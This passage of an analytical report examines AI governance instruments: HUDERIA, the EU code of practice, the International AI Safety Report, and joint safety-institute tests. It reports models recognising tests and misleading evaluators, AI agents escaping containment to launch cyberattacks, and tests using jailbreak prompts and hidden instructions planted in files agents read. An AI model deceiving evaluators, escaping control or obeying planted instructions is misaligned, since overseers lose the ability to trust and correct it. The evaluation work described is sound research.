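3. **Risk and impact assessment.** The team goes back to each harm with what it has learned. Applicants might point out that the system marks down gaps in employment, which would hurt people who took time off to care for relatives. The team also considers cumulative effects. If many employers bought the same system, one flaw could shut a person out of most jobs in a region.
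4. **Mitigation plan.** The team should prefer to avoid a harm, then to reduce it, then to restore the person's position, and only then to compensate them. It could avoid the problem with carers by removing employment gaps from the ranking. Agence Europe's *Council of Europe creates new tool to assess and mitigate impact* also uses a biased recruitment system as its example, and suggests adjusting the algorithm or adding human controls.

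The team repeats the assessment over the system's life, because the applicants, the law or the software may change.

### What governments took out

The adopted method keeps most of the institute's vocabulary and order of work. The main changes are in what it requires.

| | Turing proposal, 2021 | Adopted method, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| **Length** | More than 320 pages | 23 pages |
| **Link to the treaty** | A means of complying with it | Separate guidance that does not interpret it |
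| **Measuring risk** | A formula with four risk levels | Users choose their own method |
| **Stopping a project** | Certain answers tell the team to stop | The team weighs benefits against risks |
| **Consulting people affected** | More consultation for higher scores | A step that "can be considered" |
| **Final part** | Assurance case | Mitigation plan |

Governments had reasons for this. The formula had problems, and a bad formula that many countries use may be worse than none. Countries also have different laws. The committee that adopted the method included delegations from outside Europe, and some of the countries involved already had their own guidance, such as the US standards agency's risk framework. They could accept a flexible text without changing that guidance.

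But HUDERIA's flexibility means that two employment agencies could buy the same hiring system, both follow the method, and reach different ratings, one high risk and the other low. The method helps interoperability a little by giving officials in different countries a common set of questions, but it does not lead them to the same answers. Consistent answers would probably matter more than common questions to a company that wants to sell one product in ten countries.

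Part of the difference in length arises because the committee moved the detailed material into a later companion document, the HUDERIA Model, which it planned to finish in 2025. According to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2025), the committee adopted the first instalment that November, a set of resources for the context-based risk analysis. The Council of Europe's ministers approved them in February 2026, as its *HUDERIA Model* (2026) announced.

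By then the committee no longer existed, because its mandate had run out at the end of 2025. A successor covering other new technologies as well as AI first met in April 2026. David Leslie, the lead author of the 2021 proposal, attended as an invited expert. The Council of Europe's *Draft Meeting Report* (2026) shows the new committee still discussing stakeholder engagement, the division of responsibilities and guidelines for buying AI systems. The committee put off work on templates, although the Turing Institute had supplied a set four and a half years earlier.

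There is some evidence that people are trying the method. About 90 officials from justice ministries, data protection authorities, parliaments and elsewhere attended HUDERIA training in Strasbourg in June 2025. That September, participants at a workshop in Bucharest applied the method to a cybercrime scenario. Ukraine's digital ministry piloted the method in its "sandbox", a programme in which start-ups develop products with access to regulators. In April 2026, several civil society organisations told the new committee that they used or drew on HUDERIA.

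This is mostly evidence of interest in HUDERIA. The committee's reports contain no example of an agency that redesigned or abandoned an AI system because of an assessment. Such cases may exist but go unreported, since agencies have little reason to publicise a system they decided not to buy. The Ukrainian pilot seems the best place to look for one, because it involved real companies and products.

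The people promoting the method often helped negotiate it. Digital Watch's *The Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* notes that Jordi Ascensi Sala headed Andorra's delegation to the committee. He later served as an invited expert, training officials to use HUDERIA. Small countries can have more influence in promoting and teaching a method than in negotiating a treaty, because that work depends on who has the time and knowledge to do it.

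### The convention without enough ratifications

The Turing Institute designed its framework to help people comply with the Council of Europe convention, a treaty meant to be binding. As of 23 October 2026, the EU and twenty countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, had signed the convention, but only the EU had ratified it, so it did not bind anyone.

The EU ratified the *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* on 15 May 2026, after the European Parliament had consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The treaty enters into force only after five ratifications, including three by Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts only towards the five. Moldova, Canada and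 Israel told the new committee in April that they were working to speed up ratification. If all three ratified, two more Council of Europe members would still need to do so. At least three months must then pass after the last required ratification, so the treaty cannot take effect before February 2027.

Until then, a country that has signed the treaty is expected not to undermine its purpose but does not have to carry out its obligations. Entry into force may not change much for companies in the EU, because the treaty lets each party decide how to deal with private companies, and the EU declared that it would do so through the AI Act, which already applies.

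Parties to the convention will have to manage the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but HUDERIA's adopted text says that the method is not mandatory and is not meant as an aid to interpreting the convention. A court would therefore have little reason to treat a government's failure to use it as a breach.

### Choosing 13 drafters

The EU's code of practice had a firmer legal basis before drafting began. The AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose AI models to document them and have a copyright policy. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", which are large-scale risks from those models' advanced capabilities. The Act states these duties briefly and leaves the details to codes of practice. Without a code, a company would know that it had to evaluate its model but not which evaluations would satisfy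 the regulator.

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, regulates these models. At the end of July 2024, it invited model providers, businesses that use their models, civil society, copyright holders and academics to take part in the drafting through its *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024). Independent experts could also apply to lead one of the four working groups. The Commission says the AI Office appointed the chairs and vice-chairs from among these applicants.

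It chose 13 people. The chairs included Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning; Nuria Oliver, a Spanish computer scientist; Alexander Peukert, a German copyright lawyer; and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. Bengio was also leading the International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment that makes no recommendations, whereas the code required him to turn contested evidence into instructions for companies.

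In the terms of the first section, the 13 drafters had more credibility than legitimacy. Few people doubted that they were qualified, but it was less clear why the Commission had picked them in particular. Three members of the European Parliament, from the centre-right, liberal and green groups, asked the Commission how it was selecting chairs and how they could produce an adequate code in so little time. Euronews (2024) reported that the Commission had not replied by 30 September, when the drafting opened with an online meeting of about 1,000 people.

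### A thousand participants and three drafts

Most official descriptions of the code mention 1,000 participants, but that figure doesn't measure how many of them influenced the text. According to the European Commission, almost 430 submissions arrived in a consultation before the drafting began, and the chairs received 354 written submissions on the first draft, which they published on 14 November 2024. Even if each of the 354 came from a different participant, about two thirds of the 1,000 sent nothing in that round.

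Participants could comment in working group meetings or in writing, usually within about two weeks. The meetings were online and large, and much of the feedback came through polls. The drafters published the second draft on 19 December, three weeks after comments on the first had closed. That was too little time to weigh 354 submissions from opposed interests very carefully while also rewriting a technical document.

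The first draft was an outline that left many questions open. The second added detail, and the third, published on 11 March 2025, reorganised the text into 18 commitments. Two of these applied to all providers of general-purpose models, and 16 only to providers of the most capable ones. Written comments were due by 30 March.

The chairs had hoped to finish the code in April, but the Commission published the final version on 10 July, more than two months after the AI Act's deadline and about three weeks before the companies' duties began. Hill (2025), in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, describes its three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The number of commitments had fallen to 12, ten of them in the safety chapter. Much of the reduction came from merging commitments, so the lower number does not by itself show that the code became weaker.

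### Discrimination from first draft to final text

Following one provision through the drafts is a better test. The first draft's list of systemic risks that companies would have to assess included large-scale discrimination, along with cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control over AI systems. Large-scale discrimination stayed on the list in the second draft.

The code's third draft moved discrimination and other threats to fundamental rights to a list of risks that companies could consider but would not have to. Companies would still have to assess a short list of other risks, which now covered weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

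The legal argument for this rests on the AI Act's definition of a systemic risk, which must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. A small, old model can discriminate against job applicants as badly as a new one, so discrimination arguably doesn't qualify. A model that can help someone design a pathogen fits the definition much better. Critics pointed out that the definition also refers to negative effects on fundamental rights, and that the Act's introductory recitals list discrimination among the dangers of these models. In March 2025, several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act wrote to the Commission to object that the draft made optional what they had meant to be compulsory.

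The final code is a compromise. Providers must always assess the four risks on the short list. They must also look for other systemic risks and consider five broad types of harm as they do so, including harm to fundamental rights such as non-discrimination. A provider can therefore no longer ignore discrimination, as the third draft would have allowed. But the provider is the first to judge whether any discrimination it finds is serious enough to count as systemic. If it decides the discrimination is not, the duties to evaluate and reduce systemic risks do not apply.

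It is hard to know why the drafters moved discrimination. Companies wanted a shorter list, and their lobbying may have worked. The chairs may have found the definition convincing on its merits. It is also possible that several drafters came from research on catastrophic risks and gave those risks priority. As the first section described, experts use "safety" for different problems, and a group of 13 cannot represent all of them equally.

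### Who signed, and what a signature is worth

About two dozen companies had signed the code by the start of August 2025. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral, along with many small European firms. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and objected to the copyright rules. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the AI Act. None of the large Chinese developers had signed.

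Meta must still comply with the Act even though it refused to sign the code. The Act lets a company rely on the code to show that it is meeting its duties. A company that has not signed must show this another way, and the Commission has said that such a company may receive more requests for information. The Commission will also take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. The Commission and a board of national representatives judged the code adequate for these purposes on 1 August 2025.

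The duties began the next day, but for the first year providers faced no penalty for ignoring them. The AI Office promised that during that year it would treat signatories as acting in good faith even if they had not yet carried out every commitment. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, order changes and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers cover models released since August 2025. For older models they start in August 2027, as the European Office of Cyprus' *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* explains.

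Since August, the code has therefore served mainly as the checklist for supervision. Signatories must give the AI Office a document describing how they manage systemic risks, and a report on each of their most capable models. The AI Office can compare these with the commitments and ask about gaps. Outsiders see much less, because companies only have to publish summaries, and only where this helps to deal with the risks. The enforcement powers are also too new for anyone to judge whether companies are running tests they would otherwise have skipped. Most of the largest signatories had published their own safety frameworks before the code existed, which makes its effect harder to isolate. The smaller signatories would be more informative, but few build models powerful enough for the safety chapter to apply.

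### Company access and the charge of dilution

In August 2024, before the chairs had been named, a piece in Euronews (2024) predicted that AI companies would dominate the drafting of the EU's code of practice, although it praised the overall design of the process.

Companies had extra access. The European Commission announced from the beginning that model providers would have their own workshops with the chairs in each drafting round, in addition to the meetings open to everyone, because they were the "main addressees" of the code. This argument has some merit. Only the developers know how long an evaluation takes or what an outside tester would need, and the rules can only protect people if engineers are able to follow them. But developers also have an interest in exaggerating how hard the rules are to follow, and the chairs could not easily check their claims.

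The organisers took some steps to limit the advantage. Officials took minutes of the workshops and promised to share them with all participants. The chairs also presented their work to representatives of the 27 member states. The European Commission reported that, by the third draft, they were planning to invite civil society organisations and businesses that build on other companies' models to further discussions. But reading minutes is a poor substitute for attending, and this wider invitation came after two of the three drafts.

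The companies' greatest source of influence, however, was their ability to refuse to sign the voluntary code, and closing the workshops would not have removed it. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all refused, the Commission could not have used the code for the models that mattered most. Each large developer could threaten to refuse without attending a meeting, and Meta did refuse. The drafters could therefore push companies only until complying with the Act in some other way looked easier than signing.

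The text became weaker in some places. The third draft asked companies to make enquiries about copyright when they used datasets that someone else had collected, but the final version dropped this request. Other demands survived, and Meta's complaints suggest that the final text still constrained companies. For example, companies must bring in independent outside evaluators for their most capable models, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified.

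The number of participants also does not seem to have weakened the text. The clearest case of weakening, the treatment of discrimination, was partly reversed because people outside the industry objected. If fewer people had read the drafts, the March version might well have become final. Sorting the comments did, however, take up much of the drafters' limited time.

### Deadlines and vetoes

The code took a little over nine months from the opening meeting to publication. HUDERIA took more than three years from the institute's proposal to adoption, and parts of it are still unfinished. Subject matter does not explain most of the difference, since the code covers harder technical questions.

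At the Council of Europe, the researchers handed over their draft, and governments could rewrite any of it. The Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2024) records that the committee adopted the result as "a legally non-binding sui generis tool", meaning one that fits no existing legal category. Every delegation could press to remove whatever conflicted with its own system, and none lost anything if the work ran late. In the EU, the 13 experts controlled the draft until the end. The Commission and the national representatives then had to judge whether the code was adequate, and they had strong reasons to approve it because the law was about to apply. Companies also had a reason to cooperate, because the Act would have allowed the Commission to write the rules itself if no adequate code had been ready by August 2025.

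This arrangement is quick, but it gives a lot of public power to unelected people. The members of parliament who complained about discrimination reasonably objected that they had already debated and voted on the matter. HUDERIA is easier to defend in this respect because governments approved each part of it, although they also removed most of what could have constrained them.

The legal status of either text could change. South Korea and Egypt told the Council of Europe's new committee in April 2026 that national approaches should align with international models such as HUDERIA. If either country wrote the method into its rules for government purchasing, an employment agency there would have to complete the assessment before buying a hiring system, even if the convention never entered into force.

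## The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report covers what the most advanced general-purpose AI systems can do, what risks they pose, and how well existing methods reduce those risks. Yoshua Bengio was chairing the report when he helped draft the EU's code of practice.

The report began at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, where 30 nations agreed to build a shared understanding of AI risks. As the summit's host, Britain commissioned Bengio to produce the report and provided a secretariat, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025*.

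### Who decides the wording

Britain published the rules for the first report in February 2024. Under the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the chair makes the final decisions on the scope, writers and content, including the wording. The report must stay neutral on policy and make no recommendations.

Governments take part through an Expert Advisory Panel. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) explains that 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member for the February 2026 edition. Many nominees are academics, but some countries, including Kenya, Switzerland and Türkiye, have sent government officials. The panel meets at least twice for each report and comments on drafts. It cannot veto any of the text, and nominating a member does not mean that a government endorses the findings.

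Suppose a draft states that AI models could help an amateur make a biological weapon, and one country's nominee objects that the evidence is too weak. The secretariat collects this comment along with everyone else's, then works with Bengio to find wording that the whole panel can accept. If they can't find any, Bengio decides. The nominee sees a near-final version and, if still unhappy, can have the disagreement recorded in a footnote or appendix while the sentence remains in the report.

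The interim report of May 2024 had a page headed "Differing views". Neither full edition lists such a page in its table of contents, so the panel must have either put any later dissent in the footnotes or settled it before publication.

Most of the "over 100" experts usually mentioned in official descriptions of the report did not write it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) put the writing team at over 30, and the rest were mainly panel members and senior advisers. The total is a poor guide to who wrote the text, as is the EU code's figure of 1,000 participants.

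The secretariat recruits the writers and coordinates edits after the panel comments. Britain agreed to provide it only until governments found "a suitable long-term international home". In February 2026, its staff still came from Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Montreal where Bengio works.

Governments and companies can influence the report's content, but none of them controls it, because none can insist on a change. Officials on the panel comment on drafts, employees of a British government body coordinate the edits, and companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta review the text. The UK government's statement that there was "no industry or government influence over the content" of the first report is therefore too strong.

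### The climate panel's line-by-line approval

When the UK government announced these rules, it said that best practice at bodies such as the IPCC, the UN-backed climate panel, had inspired them. But the rules leave out the IPCC's best-known procedure, in which delegates from the member governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. The delegates meet, often for a week or more, after IPCC scientists have written the full assessment, which can run to thousands of pages. Any delegation can object to a sentence. The scientists in the room can reject wording that contradicts the underlying chapters, but they can't keep a sentence in the summary if governments won't agree to it. Under this procedure, the objecting country in the biological weapon example could hold out until the others weakened the sentence or dropped it.

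Approval takes time, although it was only a small part of the roughly eight years that the IPCC's last full assessment took. Bengio's team produced the interim report in six months. They stopped writing the first full edition on 5 December 2024, and later that month OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3, which did much better than earlier models on hard tests of programming and reasoning. Bengio (2025) added a note on these results to *International AI Safety Report*, writing that he had until recently thought one of them out of reach and warning readers that AI had gained capabilities since his team assessed the risks. The edition came out on 29 January 2025. If 30 governments had needed to approve the note, it would probably have appeared too late or contained much less.

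It is less clear which procedure makes a report more credible. Governments have used line-by-line approval to remove findings they disliked. In 2014, for example, they cut figures showing emissions by country income group from an IPCC summary, though the figures stayed in the full report. No government can remove findings from Bengio's report. But a sentence about the climate that both Saudi Arabia and the United States have approved is hard to dismiss as the view of one faction. A reader who distrusts Bengio has some reason to distrust his report, because he picks the writers and has the final say on the text.

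Approving a report commits governments to its findings somewhat, though less than the usual argument for approval suggests. In October 2018 governments approved the summary of the IPCC's report on 1.5°C of warming. Two months later, at the UN climate conference in Katowice, the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait refused to let the conference "welcome" that report. They had to refuse in public, and other countries criticised them for it. A government that ignores the AI report faces less public pressure.

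The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed one intermediate option, in which an advisory council could amend the reports of the UN's separate scientific panel on AI by a two-thirds majority for each change. This was meant to win political support without letting a single objector block a sentence. However, a large enough bloc could still change the reports' scientific findings.

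### From the interim report to the second edition

Bengio presented the interim report, the work of 75 experts, at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Ninety-six experts contributed to the first full edition, which came out in time for the Paris summit in February 2025.

By autumn 2025 a yearly report had become too slow, so the team began to publish shorter Key Updates. The first came out on 15 October and the second on 25 November, according to PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025). The October update covered new capabilities and their risks, and the November one covered safeguards. The November update reported that attackers with ten attempts can still get past a model's safeguards about half the time.

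The second full edition appeared on 3 February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit. It added scenarios and forecasts for the years to 2030, drawing on research by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute. It was still the latest edition in early December 2026, but parts of it were out of date by then. In September, Bengio told the UN Security Council that AI agents had recently escaped containment and launched coordinated cyberattacks on their own initiative.

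The warning about biological weapons shows how the wording has changed with the evidence.

| Date | Wording | Evidence behind it |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Biological attacks with AI "could emerge", but their likelihood "is debated among researchers" | Expectations about future models |
| January 2025 | No information "to confirm nor rule out" major new risks from o3 | Early test results for one unreleased model |
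| November 2025 | Three developers "could not rule out" that new models could help create biological weapons | The developers' own tests before release |
| February 2026 | Tests "could not rule out" that new models could "meaningfully help novices" develop such weapons | Tests before release at multiple companies |

The interim report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), described a possible future. By November 2025, the Second Key Update (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) could report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had tested their models and added safeguards because the results did not reassure them. This is a much weaker claim than saying the models can help someone build a weapon, since a company might add safeguards because its tests were alarming or as a precaution because they were inconclusive. The evidence also came from the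 companies themselves. The February wording is more useful to researchers because it specifies who might benefit and by how much, so an independent experiment with novices could support or undermine it.

The warning about models recognising tests also changed within four months. In the First Key Update of October 2025, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) wrote that "a small number of studies" had caught models recognising that they were being evaluated and misleading the evaluators. They stressed that most of this evidence came from laboratories. In February 2026, they wrote that it had "become more common" for models to tell tests from real use, and that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release. This change affects how to read the rest of the report, because much of its material on risk depends on such tests.

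### The missing American nominee

Saif M. Khan of the US Department of Commerce was on the panel for both the interim report and the January 2025 edition. The United States still had a representative under the Trump administration, as the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* membership list of 4 July 2025 names Abby Warren, a lawyer at the same department. The two Key Updates that autumn mention 30 countries without naming them. The February 2026 edition names 29, and the United States is the only country from the January 2025 list that is missing.

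When the second edition came out, Bengio said the United States had commented on earlier drafts but declined to put its name to the final version. The Commerce Department did not answer a journalist's question about the decision. The United States may have objected to something in the text, or it may have declined as part of a wider withdrawal from international commitments, as when it left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization that January. A year earlier, at the Paris summit, Vice President JD Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, as Axios (2025) reported. His remark is consistent with either explanation, but it was not about the report.

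The practical effect on the report was small. Researchers at American universities still wrote and advised, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI still reviewed it. The United States could have held up the summary or demanded a weaker one under the IPCC's procedure, but under Bengio's the report came out on time with one fewer country on the list. However, the report was meant to build a shared understanding between governments, and the government with the most influence over the leading AI companies no longer officially shares that understanding.

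### Mentions, use and the same few people

Governments and researchers often mention the report, but a mention is weak evidence of its influence. The Australian government's page *International AI safety report 2026* summarises the findings and names the country's panel member, as might be expected, since panel members have the job of promoting the findings in their own countries. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, a paper from November 2026, cites the second edition in a footnote, next to the preliminary report of the UN's panel.

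The summits are a better test, because the team timed each main edition for one of them. Reaching the agenda did not guarantee that a summit would address the report's concerns. Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the advocacy group Future of Life Institute, complained that the Paris summit should at least have addressed the report's security concerns, according to the Taipei Times (2025).

The clearest documented use of the report is in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), in which scientists from many countries set out what safety researchers should work on. Its organisers took research proposals from the report and similar documents, then revised them with the participants, so the report did affect its content. But five of the 14 steering committee members had worked on one or both editions of the report, Bengio as chair and Stuart Russell,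 Dawn Song, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang as senior advisers. They would presumably have brought many of the same ideas to Singapore without the report.

The EU's code of practice raises the same difficulty. At least three of its 13 drafters worked on the report: Bengio, Nuria Oliver (Spain's nominee to the panel) and Marietje Schaake (a senior adviser). The January 2025 edition, published six months before the code was final, had a section on each of the four risks that the code requires companies to assess: weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and manipulation. This overlap suggests that the report may have influenced the code, but other documents contained similar lists, and the drafters who had worked on the report had little need to consult it.

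Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, which released its preliminary report in July 2026. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel warned that by the time the evidence about AI is clear, it may be too late to act on it. Bengio and colleagues had called this problem the "evidence dilemma" in February.

The report therefore seems to have its influence largely through people, much as Haas's account of expert communities would predict. Laws or government tests that exist because of the report are much harder to identify. It would be difficult to tell whether the report had shaped the work of Britain's AI Security Institute or the reverse, because the institute's staff help to run the report's secretariat. Better evidence would be a bill whose list of risks changed after an edition came out, and whose drafters had no part in writing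 the report.

### Narrower scope and different authors

Some critics question the report's choice of risks. The January 2025 edition had sections on bias, privacy, copyright, the environment, market concentration and the global divide in AI research. The February 2026 edition has none of these. Bengio and colleagues explain that, after consultation, they narrowed the scope to "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They point out that the Bletchley Declaration emphasised such risks and that other assessments, including the UN panel's, cover broader risks.

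This is a reasonable division of labour, and a report that covered everything would be longer than the current 220 pages. But the narrower scope probably makes the report less relevant to poorer countries. Bengio and colleagues estimate that across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, fewer than 10% of people use AI. Governments there may worry more about access to AI than about the most advanced systems. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote in a foreword to the second edition that safety in the Global South is closely tied to inclusion, and called for fair access to computing power and data.

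Critics also say that too many of the authors come from the research community most concerned with catastrophic risk. The author lists give this some support. Writers for the second edition included staff of Apollo Research, Forethought and SaferAI, which work mainly on severe risks from advanced AI. The first edition's writers included Deborah Raji, who studies how to audit AI systems for bias and other failures, and Emma Strubell, known for measuring AI's energy use, but neither wrote for the second. It is unclear whether the narrower scope led to the change of authors or the other way round.

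Defenders can reply that Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two of the best-known sceptics about AI catastrophe, contributed to both editions, Kapoor as a writer and Narayanan as a senior adviser. The UK government described the approach to the interim report as "deliberately inclusive of different views", with areas of dissent highlighted. The sceptics' continued participation gives this defence some support, although they don't have the final decision on the text.

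Yoshua Bengio chairs the report and also campaigns for action on AI risk. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, he told the Council that it faced "an unprecedented threat" and urged it to act. In interviews, such as Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, he carefully separates his own opinions from his role as chair, but audiences may not remember the distinction. His campaigning makes it easier for a government that dislikes the report's findings to dismiss them as his opinions. Choosing a different chair would be unlikely to solve this problem, since most researchers eminent enough for the job have taken a public position on AI risk.

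Finally, some readers want the report to make recommendations. A minister who reads all 220 pages will know more about the risks and the available safeguards but will still have to work out what to do. Bengio told Transformer that the slow progress on managing risks "puts the ball in the hands of the policymakers". The argument against adding recommendations is that China, India, Saudi Arabia and the EU regulate AI very differently but have all nominated people to the same panel. If the report recommended specific laws, these governments would be much less likely to take part, or they would demand the right to approve every line. A government that wants instructions can commission them separately, as the EU did with its code.

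## Joint testing by government AI safety institutes

Many of the warnings in the International AI Safety Report are based on tests that companies ran on their own models. Governments began founding AI safety institutes in 2023, partly to run such tests themselves. But an institute working alone can get different results from another team testing the same model for the same danger, because one of them may have given the model more attempts, scored its answers more leniently or asked in another language.

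In November 2024, ten institutes and government offices formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to develop common methods. They came from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya is the only African member, and China and India are not members.

### The change of name

In December 2025 the members renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) became its coordinator for 2026. AISI briefly explained the renaming in a February 2026 post, *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, saying the network had "re-focused" on strengthening the science behind AI evaluation.

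A less charitable reading is that the members dropped the word "safety" to keep the United States involved. The Trump administration had already renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and Britain had changed "Safety" to "Security" in its own institute's name.

The network's technical discussions partly support this reading. When members met in San Diego in December 2025, they left open whether an evaluation should start from a theory of how the thing it measures could lead to harm, a question that a group devoted to safety might have settled early. But the institutes were concentrating on methods well before the name change, and they wrote that the test results were not the main point of either of their 2025 exercises. The new name probably describes their work better than the old one did. It also sets lower expectations, since a minister who wants to know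 whether a model is safe enough to release will get a measurement but will still have to make the decision.

### Three exercises in nine months

The members' main joint product is a series of three testing exercises. The table draws on the institutes' own reports and on *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), which found no later exercise in the public record as of October 2026.

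| | Pilot, November 2024 | Multilingual exercise, February 2025 | Agentic exercise, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Leads** | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Singapore and Japan; United Kingdom for cybersecurity | Singapore; United Kingdom for cybersecurity |
| **Models** | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in the language tests | Several unnamed models |
| **Material** | Three benchmarks, one of them in 14 languages | 699 prompts, in up to ten languages; cybersecurity benchmarks | 156 tasks in nine languages; 119 hacking tasks |
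| **Main result** | English far ahead of Yoruba and Swahili | Safeguards somewhat weaker outside English | Safe behaviour less common than in chat, and harder to score |

The pilot was small, and its three leads acknowledged "input" from other members without naming them. The two 2025 exercises involved many more institutes and produced a much fuller record of what went wrong.

All three relied mainly on open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters so that anyone with suitable hardware can run the models. This let the institutes work together without asking a company for special access. It also meant they were practising on models the public already had.

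### 699 prompts in ten languages

Companies usually test their safeguards most thoroughly in English. If a model refuses a dangerous request in English but complies with it in Korean, a Korean regulator learns little from the English results. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes looked for such gaps.

The institutes started with 699 English prompts from existing public datasets. There were 251 attempts to trick the model into ignoring its instructions, known as jailbreaking, 148 prompts on privacy, and 100 each on intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. Some of the prompts were harmless. The institutes then prepared versions in Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu, over 6,000 new prompts in all. Some languages got only part of the set. Canada's institute,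 for example, translated only the privacy and intellectual property prompts into Cantonese.

A prompt about privacy would go through the exercise as follows:

1. Kenyan staff check a Kiswahili translation of it.
2. Singapore's institute puts the Kiswahili and English versions to both models.
3. A third AI model, the "judge", marks each answer as acceptable or unacceptable, and notes whether it is a refusal.
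4. Kenyan annotators mark the Kiswahili answers themselves, using a guide from Singapore.
5. If the annotators and the judge disagree, the annotators' mark counts.

An answer was acceptable if it was relevant and did not enable or encourage harm, so a model could pass without refusing. On average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. The results in every language were within about 10 to 15% of the English results.

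Vij and colleagues call this a baseline level of safety. That seems generous to the weaker model, since about a quarter of its answers were unacceptable. The difference between the two models was about as large as the difference between languages, so a government choosing a chatbot for a public service would want to know which model was which, but the institutes kept individual results anonymous.

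Results varied considerably around the averages. Safeguards against jailbreaking were the weakest, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time. In Kiswahili, the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points on some types of harm. On privacy, both models scored lower in English than in their best other language, the stronger model by about 8% and the weaker by about 14%.

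### Checking the AI judge

Human annotation is slow and requires fluent speakers, so the institutes wanted to know whether an AI judge could replace it. The judge's marks differed from the annotators' by more than 5% in six of the ten languages. The difference was largest in Japanese, at 18.9%, and Telugu, at 15.0%.

If the institutes had used the judge alone, and it had been too lenient in every Japanese case where it disagreed with a person, it would have overstated the share of acceptable answers by 19 percentage points. That is more than the whole gap between English and the other languages, so the judge's errors could have hidden the gap. Some errors presumably went the other way and would have offset some of the lenient ones. But in the most common disagreement, a model began with a warning and then gave the harmful help anyway, and the judge often detected the warning and accepted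 the answer.

Human annotators also made mistakes. They sometimes changed their minds when they saw an answer again, and most languages had few annotators to check one another. The institutes mostly used a single run of each test, after a few repeat runs had given similar results.

Even a perfectly translated test can measure the wrong thing. Canadian staff wrote their Cantonese prompts for readers in Hong Kong but judged the answers by the law and customs of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt asked the model to infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*, but that copyright had expired in Canada at the start of 2016, so complying would not have broken Canadian copyright law. Vij and colleagues recommend adapting prompts to each culture, but the more each institute rewrites its prompts, the harder it becomes to compare results across languages.

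Singapore's institute put the exercise's datasets and metrics on Moonshot, its open-source testing toolkit, where other evaluators can reuse them. The agentic exercise that summer used much of the same procedure.

### Agents and simulated tools

Besides answering questions, an AI agent can call software tools to search files, send messages or move money, so testers have to judge a whole sequence of actions. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the institutes' attempt to do this with two agents and two AI judges.

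The tasks concerned fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Some directly asked the agent to do something harmful. In others the request was innocent, but a file or web page that the agent read contained a hidden malicious instruction. Others were innocent but ambiguous, such as a request to send something to a person whose name matches several contacts. The tools were simulated, so the agents could do no real damage.

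One agent passed 46% of the tasks on average, and the other passed 23%. Even the highest scores for a particular type of task were below the lowest category score in the multilingual exercise. Seah and colleagues treat this as only suggestive evidence that agents are harder to make safe, because the two exercises used different models, tasks and languages.

The scoring is another reason for caution, because the pass rate partly measured competence. In the ambiguous tasks, an agent that could not operate the tools failed even if it did nothing dangerous. Agents failed to carry out about 30% of the innocent tasks in English. An agent could also pass by luck, for instance by copying a hidden instruction as ordinary text without treating it as a command.

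The formula for the pass rate had a related weakness:

**Pass rate = tasks marked "pass" ÷ all tasks**

Annotators could mark a task "not applicable" when a technical failure made it impossible to judge, but such tasks stayed in the pass rate's denominator. If an annotator marks 40 tasks out of 100 as passes, 40 as failures and 20 as not applicable, the agent's pass rate is 40%. A colleague who instead splits those 20 tasks evenly between pass and fail would report 50% for the same behaviour. Seah and colleagues found that annotators did differ in this way.

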